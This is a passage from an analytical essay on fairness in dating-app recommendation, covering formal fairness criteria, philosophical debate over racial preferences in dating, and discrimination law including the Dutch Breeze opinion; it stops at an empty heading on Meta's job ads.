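Computer scientists have tried to define when preferences excuse a gap. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, allow groups to fare differently as long as neither would gain from a specified alternative. Write B(z, θ) for the share of group z that gets the favourable decision under rule θ. They propose two conditions:

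Preferred treatment: B(z, θ_z) ≥ B(z, θ_z′) for all groups z and z′

Preferred impact: B(z, θ) ≥ B(z, θ_parity) for every group z

Suppose a lender uses separate models for men and women. The men's model approves 60% of men, and the women's model would approve 45%. The women's model approves 50% of women, and the men's model would approve 40%. Each group does better under its own model, so the lender meets the first condition. The lender also meets the second if the best rule with equal approval rates would approve 45% of each group, because both groups' current approval rates are higher.

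Zafar and colleagues use "preference" in a narrow sense. They assume that a group wants as many favourable decisions as possible, and they note that a rule that benefits the group as a whole may leave some of its members worse off.

Preferred impact also rarely allows unequal exposure on a dating app, because the number of places on users' lists is usually fixed. Suppose 90% of users belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the average user appears on E lists, which is also each group's average under parity. Then 0.9 × A's average exposure + 0.1 × B's average exposure = E. If one group gets more than E, the other must get less, so both can get at least E only if both get exactly E. Preferred impact therefore requires the same exposure as demographic parity.

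Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, take account of what each person actually wants. They start from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should have similar chances. Let π(i) be person i's chances of each outcome, let D measure how much two people's chances differ, and let d(i, j) measure how different the two people are in ways that matter for the decision. Individual fairness requires:

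D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Another standard, envy-freeness, requires that nobody prefer another person's chances to their own. Preference-informed fairness combines the two. For every pair i and j, there must be some alternative set of chances p such that:

D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p

Each person must like her own treatment at least as much as some treatment that would be individually fair compared with the other person's. Suppose the difference between two students is 0.1, and one has a 60% chance of an interview. If the other student also wants the interview, she must have at least a 50% chance. If she would rather not have it, her chance can be zero.

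In an example from Kim and colleagues, three equally qualified students each prefer a different employer. Individual fairness would require giving them the same chances with every employer, even though all three could have their first choice. Envy-freeness would allow the first choices, but it would also give a much weaker student who wanted one of their interviews grounds for complaint. Preference-informed fairness allows the first choices without giving the weaker student those grounds.

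They also give a version for groups. Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The gap is acceptable only if at least 30 of the 50 women who did not see the ad preferred not to see it. In that case, showing the ad to 30 of those women would achieve parity without making any woman better off. If only ten preferred not to see it, the platform would be withholding the ad from women who wanted it.

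The test depends on the women's actual preferences, so a guess based on what other women click does not satisfy it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a qualified parent who would rather see ads for toys than for a technology job. But a mother who clicks on toy ads may still want to hear about jobs, and an advertising system could easily take her clicks as evidence that she doesn't. Kim and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows people's preferences, and warn that estimates of those preferences may be less accurate for minorities. They also accept that fairness may require going against what individuals want in some legal settings.

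Preference-informed fairness does not excuse a gap that other people's choices produce. The driver in the earlier example would prefer to keep his job, so his passengers' prejudice does not help the platform pass the test. But if the platform used ratings to measure how similar two drivers are, a driver whom prejudiced passengers had marked down would count as less qualified, and the test would permit worse treatment. The test therefore depends on an unbiased measure of similarity, which the paper assumes.

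### Two descriptions of one suggestion

When a dating app shows Ben's profile to Ann, Ann gets a suggestion and Ben gets exposure. If the app never shows Ann his profile because she avoids men of his race, the omission matches her own preference, but Ben loses exposure because of someone else's preference.

Whether the two descriptions conflict depends on the pattern of preferences. The app described earlier has 90 users in group A and 10 in group B, and it shows each user the five people they are most likely to like.

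| Pattern | What B users see | Lists on which each B user appears | Would B users prefer A users' exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-group preference | Only B profiles, which they prefer | 5 on average, all belonging to B users | No |
| Hierarchy | Only A profiles, which they prefer | 0 | Yes |

When users prefer their own group, the app passes the preference-informed test for both suggestions and exposure. When preferences follow a hierarchy, it passes for suggestions but fails for exposure if A and B users count as similar. B users also get no matches, because the A users they like never see them. An auditor who checked only whether users liked their suggestions would approve the app in both cases.

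The formula requires a measure of similarity, and people disagree about what that measure should be in dating. B users are less popular than A users only because of their race. A defender of the app could cite this difference in popularity to argue that the two groups are not relevantly similar, but that argument has the same flaw as using biased ratings to compare drivers. Assuming instead that all users are equally entitled to exposure is also a moral judgement.

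Some researchers treat exposure as a separate interest. *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Tomita, 2024) applies envy-freeness to each user's opportunity to be recommended. It finds that recommendations chosen to produce the most matches are likely to distribute this opportunity very unequally. A platform can therefore increase its total number of matches while making some users worse off.

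In *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings*, Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2021) show how one side's prejudice can make fairness difficult even for a well-meaning designer. They study the assignment of doctors to hospitals. An assignment is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Suppose two equally qualified doctors both prefer City Hospital to Rural Hospital, but City prefers the one without children. The only stable assignment sends the parent to Rural. A coin toss would treat the doctors equally, but half the time it would produce an unstable assignment, with the childless doctor at Rural.

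Karni and colleagues prove that when hospitals' preferences can be unfair, no algorithm in a broad class that includes the standard methods can guarantee an outcome that is both fair and stable. A dating app has even less control, because it can decide only who sees whom. Under the hierarchy, equal exposure would help B users, but viewers would still like their profiles less often. The comparison with hospitals is also limited, because most people would agree that a hospital should not reject applicants for being parents, while people disagree about whether daters' racial preferences deserve the same criticism.

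### When the app fails its own users

Some disparities in dating do not raise this problem. In *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether recommenders work equally well for people of different sexual orientations. They used data from a Czech dating site with 220,970 users and about 17 million ratings. The site did not record orientation, so they divided users into three groups by the share of their ratings that went to the opposite sex: under a third, between one and two thirds, and over two thirds. Most users were in the last group.

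The researchers trained three recommenders and tested how well each predicted whom users would interact with. All three generally worked best for the majority. The average performance gap between groups was more than half the average performance. One likely cause is that the majority supplied most of the training data. Another is that the recommenders matched minority users' past choices less closely. For example, if 80% of the people a woman has rated are women but only half of her suggestions are, the suggestions differ from her past choices by 30 percentage points.

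Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. Giving smaller groups more weight in training reduced the measured unfairness by 5% to 24%, but also lowered average performance by 0.2% to 4%. Reordering each list so that its mix of men and women was closer to the user's own history improved both fairness and accuracy. They tested both remedies on stored ratings, not with people using the repaired system. The grouping is also only a rough guide to orientation, because it counts everyone a user rated, whatever the score.

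When an app gives some users worse suggestions because it predicts their preferences less accurately, the bias is ordinary, like that of a speech recogniser that misunderstands some accents. More accurate predictions can give these users the suggestions they would choose themselves. But when viewers' preferences follow a racial hierarchy, predicting them more accurately can reduce the exposure of the group that is already worse off.

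## Whether racial preferences in dating deserve to be served

A dating app that predicted its users' racial preferences perfectly would still have to decide whether to act on them. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly argued about whether someone who prefers or avoids partners of a certain race does anything wrong. That dispute matters to the company but doesn't settle what it should do, because a person may be free to hold a preference even if nobody else has a good reason to serve it.

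### Intimacy as a matter of justice

In *Sexual Racism*, Bedi (2015) makes the most direct case against these preferences. He defines sexual racism as ranking possible partners by race in a way that reinforces racial hierarchy or stereotypes, and argues that it is a social injustice as well as a private wrong.

Bedi's argument starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as liberty, income and the basis for self-respect. Justice governs how a society distributes them. Bedi adds the opportunity for a mutual romantic relationship to the list, because nearly everyone wants one at some time, being desired supports self-respect, and money can't reliably buy love. He concludes that if race limits this opportunity in a way that helps sustain a hierarchy, the limit is unjust, as it would be in employment.

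Bedi also argues that daters lack the excuses people offer for using race elsewhere. Defenders of racial profiling can at least appeal to public safety, but he thinks daters usually aren't using race as a proxy for anything else. His main evidence comes from OkCupid, which scored how well two users' answers to a long list of questions matched. The scores were about equal across races, just as they were across star signs. Replies to messages did not vary by star sign but varied considerably by race.

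This is fair evidence that race affected replies beyond anything the questions measured. It gives less support to Bedi's stronger claim that only favouritism or disgust can explain the gap, because the score did not include appearance and may have missed other reasons, such as expecting trouble from relatives. He also cites the tenfold gap in black and white users' messages to each other, but the difference in the groups' sizes alone could produce that.

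### The comparison with height and looks

People often defend a racial preference by saying that it is just a preference. Zheng (2016), in *Why Yellow Fever Isn't Flattering*, sets out this defence as an argument with two premises: there is nothing wrong with preferring a certain hair or eye colour, and a preference for physical traits associated with race is no different. If both are true, there is nothing wrong with the racial preference either.

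Bedi rejects the second premise because governments have enslaved and segregated people by race, never by height, and because race is a social category as well as a set of physical features. He cites studies in which people responded less favorably to the same photograph when it was given a different name or stated race. In those cases, at least, they were responding to the category, since the face had not changed.

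Preferences also differ in how many people share them. Suppose each of 100 users rules out 20 of 100 profiles. If their choices are spread evenly across the profiles, each profile loses about 20 possible admirers. If everyone rules out the same 20 profiles, those 20 people lose all their possible admirers, while the other 80 lose none. Users are equally choosy in both cases, and no user need be more unkind in the second.

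Shared tastes can't be the whole answer, though, because many women prefer taller men, and short men could make the same complaint. Critics of racial preference have to add that the people who lose out in dating also lose out elsewhere because of the same trait. O'Shea, in *Sexual Desire and Structural Injustice*, uses the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage, in which no single wire would stop the bird but all of them together do. On this view, height is a less serious case than race but not a completely different one. Zheng goes further and is quite sympathetic to the view that preferences for conventional good looks are themselves unfair.

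The comparison with sex is harder to answer. If it is unjust to rule out partners by race, it may seem equally unjust for a straight man to rule out men. Bedi replies that preferring one sex is a preference for certain bodies, like a preference about height, and that it is often central to a gay person's identity. The first reply is awkward because he treats race differently from height on the grounds that the law has discriminated by race, and the law has also discriminated by sex. Zheng observes that most people don't feel demeaned by a partner whose attraction depends on their sex. Straight and gay people's preferences also don't combine to rank one sex above the other. Many people want men and many want women, whereas under a racial hierarchy most groups avoid the same people.

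### Whether the preference makes someone a racist

The philosopher Raja Halwani defends people with racial desires in *Racial Sexual Desires*, first published in 2017. He rejects three arguments for calling them racist, based on discrimination, exclusion and stereotypes. He says some people with racial desires are racists, but not because of those desires. In a revised version, Halwani (2022) added an appendix criticising the essays published on the subject since 2017.

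Zheng, who quotes the manuscript of Halwani's original essay, reports that Halwani uses the example of a man who is not attracted to thin people. Nobody accuses that man of unfair discrimination, and Halwani sees no better reason to accuse a man who desires only Asian women. Before calling someone racist, he would check whether the desire involves stereotypes, whether those stereotypes also affect the person's behaviour outside sex, and whether the person endorses them.

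These tests are sensible for judging an individual, but someone who swipes past a profile reveals none of the information they require. Halwani also limits the argument to sexual relationships, excluding the love and marriage that many users of dating apps are looking for. And even if no user is racist, the people they all pass over are still worse off.

The best-known evidence on whether tolerance of racial preferences in dating goes with racist attitudes in general comes from Callander, Newman and Holt (2015), in *Is Sexual Racism Really Racism?* In 2011 they asked 2,177 gay and bisexual men in Australia how acceptable they found racial preferences on online sex and dating profiles, and measured the men's attitudes to race in general. Many of the men tolerated sexual racism, and almost every factor associated with racist attitudes in general was also associated with this tolerance.

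The result makes it hard to claim that racial attraction is never related to racism. But the survey measured what the men found acceptable rather than whom they pursued, and a man may tolerate other people's profiles because he believes in free choice. It was also conducted online in one country, and a correlation across thousands of men can't show why any one of them has a preference. The result therefore doesn't refute Halwani's position, since he agrees that some people with racial desires are racists.

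The result may not apply to heterosexuals either. Robinson and Frost (2018), in *LGBT Equality and Sexual Racism*, conclude from earlier studies that racial preferences are especially strong among gay men. They suggest that mainstream gay culture may teach men to connect race with desire, and propose a study to test this.

### The burden of being preferred

Some people have the opposite complaint, that others want them because of their race. Zheng examines "yellow fever", an exclusive or nearly exclusive preference for Asian women among people who aren't Asian. Critics usually say it comes from stereotypes, and Zheng finds considerable support for this, including a study of men with the preference. Almost all of them first denied that Asian women are submissive and then indicated that they are. But nobody can be certain where a particular man's desire came from, and it might simply go back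 to a first girlfriend.

Zheng therefore argues from the effects on the women. In interviews and published accounts, Asian American women describe feeling replaceable by any other Asian woman and judged by a separate standard, as "sexy for an Asian." Many constantly wonder why a man is interested. If one in ten of the men who write to a woman cares mainly about her race, and she can't tell which one, she has reason to doubt them all. White women seldom have to work out whether a man is interested in them mainly for their race.

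Most of this evidence is testimony, so it shows what the burden is like but not how many women feel it. The men who agreed to interviews may also have been extreme cases. And if the doubt arises regardless of a particular man's motives, it is hard to say that he has wronged anyone. Zheng largely accepts this. She blames a social pattern and asks people with such preferences to examine them and help change it.

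Her argument matters for auditing apps because more exposure isn't always a benefit. If an app lets men ask to see only Asian women, Asian women's profiles will appear more often, and an audit that counts exposure will record a gain. But the women may regard some of that attention as the problem, and the company would have to ask them to find out.

### No duty to desire

Nobody is obliged to desire anyone else, and the main critics of racial preference don't claim otherwise. Bedi thinks the choice of a partner is so central to a person's life that the state must not coerce it. In The Nation's *Desire in Our Times*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes the challenge as making a political complaint about desire without implying that anyone is entitled to sex.

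O'Shea tries to meet this challenge by locating the injustice in the social processes that shape attraction, rather than in any one person's refusal. He borrows the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, which occurs when such processes leave some people dominated, or without the means to develop their abilities, while others gain. Domination here means having little say over the conditions in which one acts. O'Shea thinks Asian men may suffer it when a stereotype of passivity makes them less desired and they have little power to change it. Black women with fewer chances of a long-term relationship may lose intimacy and the financial benefits of a two-earner household. No single dater causes either loss, so O'Shea wants people to share responsibility for changing the processes.

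One objection is that this asks the impossible, since people don't choose whom they are attracted to. O'Shea answers with a comparison from the philosophers Mitchell and Wells. People can't just decide to like mushrooms, but some come to like them by eating them. Meeting a wider range of people may change sexual tastes in a similar way. Such change has limits, as gay conversion therapy shows, since it is harmful and usually fails. In *Intimate Discrimination*, Emens (2009) thinks it unclear how far desire can change, and expects exposure to affect some people but not others.

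Another objection is that deliberately retraining one's desires would insult the people it is meant to help. Few people want a partner who overcame an aversion to them out of duty. This is a good reason to reject a duty to retrain desires, but it doesn't count against changing which profiles people see, because an app can show Ann a profile without requiring her to like it.

### Who arranges the meetings

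Desire also depends on who meets whom. Emens imagines a school system that teaches disabled and non-disabled teenagers in separate buildings. Few couples would form between the two groups, whatever the pupils' original preferences. If the schools merged, more would form over time. No pupil has to behave badly in either case, and the authorities that design the schools influence the result without choosing anyone's partner.

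Other scholars apply the same reasoning to race. Maldonado (2024) argues in *Removing the Barriers to Interracial Relationships* that bans on interracial marriage, segregation and discriminatory immigration rules shaped Americans' romantic preferences. *Interracial Intimacy and the Limits of Legal Analysis* (Robinson, 2024), a comment on her book, says much of the book documents how several laws together make it harder for people of different races to meet. This history weakens the claim that a racial preference is purely private, but it can't show on its own that the preference is wrong. Laws also steered people towards partners of the opposite sex for centuries, and few would conclude that a dating site should stop letting users choose between men and women.

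Websites also arrange meetings. In *Structural Dimensions of Romantic Preferences*, Robinson (2008) studied gay dating sites, where men of colour faced pressure to fit sexual roles based on race. Black men were expected to be dominant and Asian men submissive. According to Bedi, Robinson suggested that lawmakers consider regulating design decisions that produce, worsen or facilitate racial preferences.

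Emens would keep lawsuits out of people's intimate choices. She wants the state to remove burdens on interracial relationships, such as residential segregation, but not to encourage those relationships. Bedi goes further, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that justice requires racial integration, including in friendship, dating and marriage. A company that followed Emens would try not to keep willing people apart, while one that followed Anderson would have some reason to bring people of different races together even if they hadn't asked.

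Both arguments concern justice in public institutions, and a dating company might reply that it isn't a public institution. But it has a large influence on who meets whom. Nader cites a 2017 survey in which 39% of the American couples had met online, compared with 27% in a restaurant or bar. An app also shapes whom people meet more directly than a city's street plan does, because it decides which person each user sees next.

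### Minority members who prefer their own group

Several authors would judge a black woman's wish to date only black men differently from a white woman's wish to date only white men. Emens gives reasons for the black woman's preference that don't involve contempt for outsiders, such as preserving a culture, taking pride in a community that others look down on, and making a family that feels safe from a hostile world. She also imagines a dating site user who selects every race except white because she fears that her own culture would disappear into the dominant one. Similarly, some deaf people would prefer a deaf spouse.

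Bedi allows that it may not be unjust for a black person to announce a preference for black partners to challenge racist standards of beauty. Most people with such a preference probably have less political motives, but their preference may not be unjust either, since under his definition only preferences that reinforce hierarchy or stereotypes are. He leaves open whether justice requires people to ignore race altogether, which would remove the exception.

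The asymmetry is easiest to defend by its effects. Suppose 90% of an app's users are white and 10% are black. If black users consider only each other, a white user loses 10% of his possible partners, but if white users consider only each other, a black user loses 90% of hers. Black users who want a partner of their own race also need more help from the app than white users who want the same. If the app shows profiles in random order, almost every profile a white user sees is white, while a black user has to look through ten profiles on average to find a black one.

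Minority and dominant groups differ less in their reasons for preferring same-race partners than in the effects of those preferences. Mainly minority members want to avoid racism in their own homes, but anyone can want a partner who shares their culture. Emens lists reasons that a member of a dominant group might give, including common references, an easier time with relatives, and worry about the discrimination that mixed-race children might face. She adds that it may be impossible to separate such reasons from hostility or stereotyping. For example, someone who cites their relatives' disapproval may only be passing on the relatives' prejudice.

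The pattern of a person's choices can help distinguish a preference for a shared culture from an aversion to particular races. Someone who wants a partner from her own culture has little reason to strongly prefer one outside group over another. Yet white women in the study by Hitsch and colleagues avoided Asian men far more than Hispanic men. Culture might explain part of this gap, because some groups have more in common than others, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap was much smaller when white men chose among Asian and Hispanic women.

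The same test limits the exception for minorities to people who favour their own group or avoid the dominant one, so it doesn't excuse one minority for avoiding another. Asian women on OkCupid favoured Asian men but also marked black men down. Pride in their own community can justify favouring Asian men, but not marking black men down. A preference for one's own group is therefore easier to defend than an aversion to a particular other group, whoever holds it.

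### Preferences that should count for less

A company may say that it only maximises its users' satisfaction. Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences, from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), challenges this defence. A personal preference is about what someone wants for himself, and an external preference is about what others should get.

Suppose an app considers showing black users' profiles more often. The change would give 40 users better suggestions and 30 users worse ones. Another 30 users disapprove of interracial dating, though their own suggestions would stay the same. If the company counts only what users want for themselves, 40 favor the change and 30 oppose it. If it also counts the disapproval, 60 oppose it. Dworkin objects to counting the disapproval because doing so gives some people's interests less weight when others think less of them, which contradicts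 the promise to count everybody equally.

Most dating preferences look personal, since Ann is choosing a partner for herself, but Dworkin thought some personal preferences depended on external ones. His example was a white law student who wants white classmates. The student wants this for himself, but usually because he thinks less of black people, so Dworkin would exclude his preference from the calculation too. A racial preference in dating could be like the student's, or it could come from shared culture or from attraction without contempt. The app records only swipes, so it can't tell which kind of preference a user has.

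Dworkin was writing about what can justify government policy. His argument doesn't forbid Ann's preference, and a private company has less obligation than a government to treat everyone as an equal. The argument applies most clearly to a recommender that pools its users' likes. If many users avoid black men and the app then shows fewer black men to everyone, those users' tastes have helped determine what other people get. Even if their preferences were purely personal, the app has given them the effect of external ones.

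A second argument for giving some preferences less weight concerns how people came to have them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want less because they can't get more. They warn that satisfying such a preference may be poor evidence that the person is doing well or that the limits on her choices were fair.

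A black woman who stops writing to men of other races because they seldom reply may eventually say that she prefers black men. If an app takes this at face value and shows her only black men, it uses a preference produced by exclusion to justify continuing that exclusion. The idea that a preference can come from resignation fits a white user from an all-white suburb less well, since she hasn't resigned herself to anything. Her preference may come from never having met people of other races, which is a reason to think it could change but not that it makes her worse off.

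This argument can easily rule out too many preferences. Every taste has a history, and few people grew up in a just society, so an app that ignored all preferences with unjust causes would also have to ignore the black woman's wish for a shared culture. A better test is whether the preference would persist if the user had a wider choice. The evidence suggests that some would not, at least for a while. In Lewis's OkCupid study, users who replied to someone of another race then started more interracial conversations, but only for about a week.

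Neither argument entitles a company to decide what its users really want. But an adaptive preference is weaker evidence that a skewed list is good for the person who gets it. The company's defence is weakest when its own earlier lists helped form the preference.

### Holding a preference and serving it

An app can serve a racial preference in several ways, and the freedom to choose one's own partner doesn't support them all equally.

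| What the app does | What the user has decided | Does freedom to choose a partner require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets her decline any profile | Whether she wants this person | Yes |
| Offers a filter by race | To exclude people before seeing them | No, but it saves her time |
| Infers a racial preference from her likes | Nothing about race as such | No |
| Shows her fewer people of one race because other users avoid them | Nothing | No |

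Bedi relies on the difference between the first two rows. He would let daters refuse anyone but would stop websites from offering searches by race, which treat race as a trait like height and make exclusion effortless. In a 2019 chapter also called *Sexual Racism*, he argues that platforms facilitate sexual racism when they steer users to discriminate by race. One drawback he doesn't discuss is that his proposal would also take the search away from black users whose preference for black partners he thinks may be just, and who need the search more than white users do.

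The company can defend serving these preferences. Nader accepts that recommendations help people find something they like sooner, and an app has to put somebody first on each list. Serving a preference may also spare the people it excludes. If a man will never reply to a black woman, showing him her profile doesn't help her and may expose her to an insult.

That last argument is convincing when the preference is firm and the user has stated it. It is weaker when the app has inferred a mild preference from a few swipes, because the woman then misses the chance to meet men who might have liked her. She also can't object, because she can't see which lists have left her out. A company that wants to protect her could ask her whether she would rather appear on fewer lists or risk more rejections.

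Halwani's defence doesn't help the company much. Even if a user does nothing wrong by having a racial desire, it doesn't follow that a business should infer that desire from his behaviour and change other people's chances to suit it. Bedi's argument doesn't settle the matter against the company either, since refusing to serve a preference that is unjust in its effects can do more harm than good. The case for serving a preference is strongest when the user has asked for it and has a reason, such as shared culture, that doesn't involve ranking other groups. It is weakest when the app applies some users' aversion to others who have never shown it, because then it isn't serving those other users' preferences.

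## What discrimination law says when customers prefer one group

Businesses have often defended discrimination by saying that their customers want it. Courts in the United States and the European Union have mostly rejected this defence when the customers are airline passengers or corporate clients, but they have left people free to choose whom they live with. Both positions are relevant to a dating app, which is a business whose customers are choosing partners.

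### Customers' wishes at work

In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan American Airlines, which hired only women for the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination, allows an employer to hire by sex only if the work requires it. The trial court sided with Pan Am. It found that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, and that women were better at reassuring anxious passengers and giving personal service.

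The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), ruling that an employer must show business necessity, not just convenience. An airline's main function is to carry people safely, and nobody had suggested that male stewards would interfere with that. Pan Am already employed 283 of them on foreign flights. The court allowed customer preference to count only when the company could not otherwise perform its primary function. It reasoned that Congress had passed the law largely to overcome such prejudices, so they could not justify breaking it.

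Pan Am also argued that an applicant's sex was the best initial test available, because few men had the right personality and finding them was impracticable. If 60% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants would be good at comforting passengers, hiring only women would triple the success rate compared with hiring only men, but it would also exclude the one man in five who would do well. The court said Pan Am could consider each applicant's ability but could not exclude all men just because most might perform poorly, so an accurate prediction about a group was no defence.

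The rule is stricter for race, because the exception in Title VII covers religion, sex and national origin but not race. An American employer can't defend a refusal to hire black waiters by proving that white diners would stay away.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position in a case about religion. Asma Bougnaoui was a design engineer at Micropole, a French IT consultancy. After she visited a client, it complained that her Islamic headscarf had upset some of its staff and asked that there be "no veil next time". She refused to remove it for client visits, and Micropole dismissed her in 2009 in a letter that praised her competence. EU law allows an employer to require a characteristic that the job genuinely demands. The court ruled in *Bougnaoui and ADDH* (2017) that the nature of the work must objectively dictate such a requirement, and that an employer cannot justify one by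 its willingness to satisfy a customer.

Under the judgment, Micropole could have tried to defend the dismissal if it had applied a general rule against all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The difference in treatment would then have been based indirectly rather than directly on religion, and the company could have tried to justify the rule as a policy of neutrality towards customers. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that in a later case the same court required an employer to have a genuine need for the aim it puts forward.

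A manager who removes a worker at a client's request openly acts on the client's prejudice. A recommender's formula looks more like a general rule because it applies to everybody, even if the system learned it from customers' prejudiced choices.

### Choosing a roommate

The main American case on intimate choice concerned Roommate.com, a site for people who want to share a home. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them. It also asked what they preferred in a roommate on the same points, and used the answers to match people and filter searches. Two fair-housing groups sued under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in the sale or rental of a "dwelling".

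The company lost in 2008 and won in 2012, but the two rulings were on different questions. In 2008 the federal appeals court considered only whether the company was immune under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court held that the company was immune for a box in which users could write whatever they liked, but not for its compulsory questions, search filters or matching system. A lower court then found that those three features broke the housing law.

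The Ninth Circuit overturned that finding in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012). It read "dwelling" as an independent living unit, so the law does not cover the choice of a roommate. The court accepted that another reading was possible, but thought it would raise serious constitutional problems. The US Constitution protects intimate relationships from undue state interference, and courts identify these relationships by their size, purpose and selectivity, and by whether they exclude outsiders. The judges gave the examples of an Orthodox Jew who needs a kosher kitchen and a woman who doesn't want to share a bathroom with a man. Because users could lawfully choose roommates on such grounds, the site could lawfully help them do it. The company could rely on its users' right to intimate association, though it had no such right itself.

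The reasoning helps dating companies, since the court counted romantic partners among the few people closer to someone than a roommate. It helps them less when they infer preferences, because Roommate.com sorted people by preferences its users had stated. If an app hides black men from Ann because women with similar likes avoided them, it isn't following a choice Ann made. Roommate.com asked about sex, sexual orientation and children, not race, although the court's reading of "dwelling" would apply equally to race. The court was interpreting housing laws, so a court applying another statute would have to decide the issue anew.

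The 2008 decision also leaves a gap. An app that asks users which races they want to see and filters by their answers closely resembles Roommate.com, but the owner of an app that learns from likes could argue that it only arranges other people's profiles by a neutral formula and deserves immunity.

### What Breeze suspected

The Dutch case addressed what a company owes the people its algorithm seldom shows, a question the American case did not address. It concerned Breeze, a dating app founded in 2020 that has about 30,000 active users a month. The app has no chat function. When two people like each other, it arranges a date at a partner bar or restaurant and charges them for it. Breeze does not ask users about their ethnicity or let them filter by it.

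Some users told Breeze in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. The company then checked the app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. Thomas Crul, a Breeze analyst, wrote that the algorithm might be reinforcing human prejudices, according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*.

Breeze's explanation resembles the earlier example of an app with a 90/10 split. Most Breeze users are light-skinned, and Breeze assumed that people tend to prefer their own ethnicity, so dark-skinned users would have a lower average chance of a match and be shown less often.

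Breeze took its suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which reviews discrimination cases and issues non-binding opinions that resemble court judgments. Breeze asked whether it could adjust the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances. Equinet reports that the case also raised the issue of using personal data to make the correction.

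### Why the Institute called it indirect discrimination

In its 2023 opinion, the Institute said that users are legally free to prefer people of a certain ethnicity when choosing a date. But the Dutch Equal Treatment Act forbids businesses to discriminate in offering goods and services, and the Institute decided that Breeze offers a service because it actively brings people together. The company is responsible for whether one user sees another's profile, and if the app works considerably worse for dark-skinned users, they have less access to that service.

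The test under Dutch law is only whether an apparently neutral practice particularly affects people of a certain ethnicity. An app that copied its users' likes exactly could therefore discriminate, and the Institute did not ask for proof that this app amplified its users' preferences. Amplification matters more when the company tries to justify the effect, because it can hardly claim to need a larger skew than its users' own preferences would produce.

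The Institute ruled out direct discrimination on the grounds that the algorithm used profile texts and likes but not photographs, and so had no data that indicated ethnicity. This is the least convincing step in its reasoning, since text can reveal ethnicity, as the Singapore résumé study showed, and likes can act as a proxy for it. Some legal scholars, including Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argue that biased algorithms can sometimes discriminate directly even when nobody intends it. The distinction matters because a company can defend indirect discrimination by showing a good enough reason for it, while the law offers hardly any defence for direct racial discrimination in services.

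### Why Breeze had to correct it

The Institute concluded that Breeze was both allowed and required to prevent the discriminatory effect. It added that doing so would not be positive discrimination, which Dutch law permits only when the advantage is reasonably proportionate to the inequality it addresses.

That test can be demanding. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women, and the Institute found the policy too broad. It approved a later version that covered only disciplines where women held less than 35% of posts. Breeze did not have to pass this test, because the Institute thought a correction would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

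Suppose dark-skinned people are 10% of an app's users and get 5% of the exposure. On this reasoning, raising their share of exposure to 10% removes a disadvantage. Raising it to 15% would presumably count as positive discrimination, and the company would have to show that it was proportionate. The opinion gave no method for determining when exposure is equal, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that current law has no rules on measuring discrimination in digital systems. The choice between parity and exposure in proportion to likes therefore remains open.

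Courts elsewhere in Europe might be less permissive. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an analysis by Hilde Weerts and colleagues, who expect judges to treat changes made for fairness like hiring quotas. The Court of Justice has accepted quotas only under strict conditions, for example to break ties between candidates. Weerts and her colleagues think it would be a mistake to treat a change like a quota when it repairs a bias the system already had, and they agree with the Institute about Breeze.

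### What the opinion left undecided

Nobody tested statistically whether the app showed dark-skinned users less often. The Institute accepted Breeze's account of its users' preferences and its algorithm, so the opinion is not evidence that this happened. The account is plausible, because studies in the United States and Europe have found that daters tend to prefer their own ethnicity. But Breeze had not measured the size of the effect, so it could not tell when it had corrected enough. The Institute has since commissioned *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report on the uses and limits of quantitative methods for detecting and preventing discrimination by algorithms.

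A month later, the Institute decided a case brought by a dark-skinned student, who complained that exam software used by the Free University in Amsterdam had failed to recognise her face. The university used measurements to prove that the software had not put her at a greater disadvantage than light-skinned students, and the Institute rejected that part of her complaint.

The Institute also did not decide whether Breeze had broken the law. Indirect discrimination is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary, but Breeze had not offered a justification and the Institute did not look for one. The instruction to remove the effect therefore applies only if Breeze cannot justify the disparity.

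De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have succeeded. Helping people find partners is probably a legitimate aim, and the company could probably show that its algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions. Showing that the algorithm was necessary would be hardest. Suppose it arranges 1,000 dates a week and random suggestions would arrange 400. If another affordable method would arrange 970 and show dark-skinned users as often as everyone else, Breeze would struggle to show that it needed the existing one. If the best such alternative arranged only 600, Breeze would have a much stronger case. Dating companies publish little about their algorithms, so a court would have few alternatives to compare, and the outcome could depend on how seriously Breeze had looked for one.

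### The ruling on Meta's job advertisements

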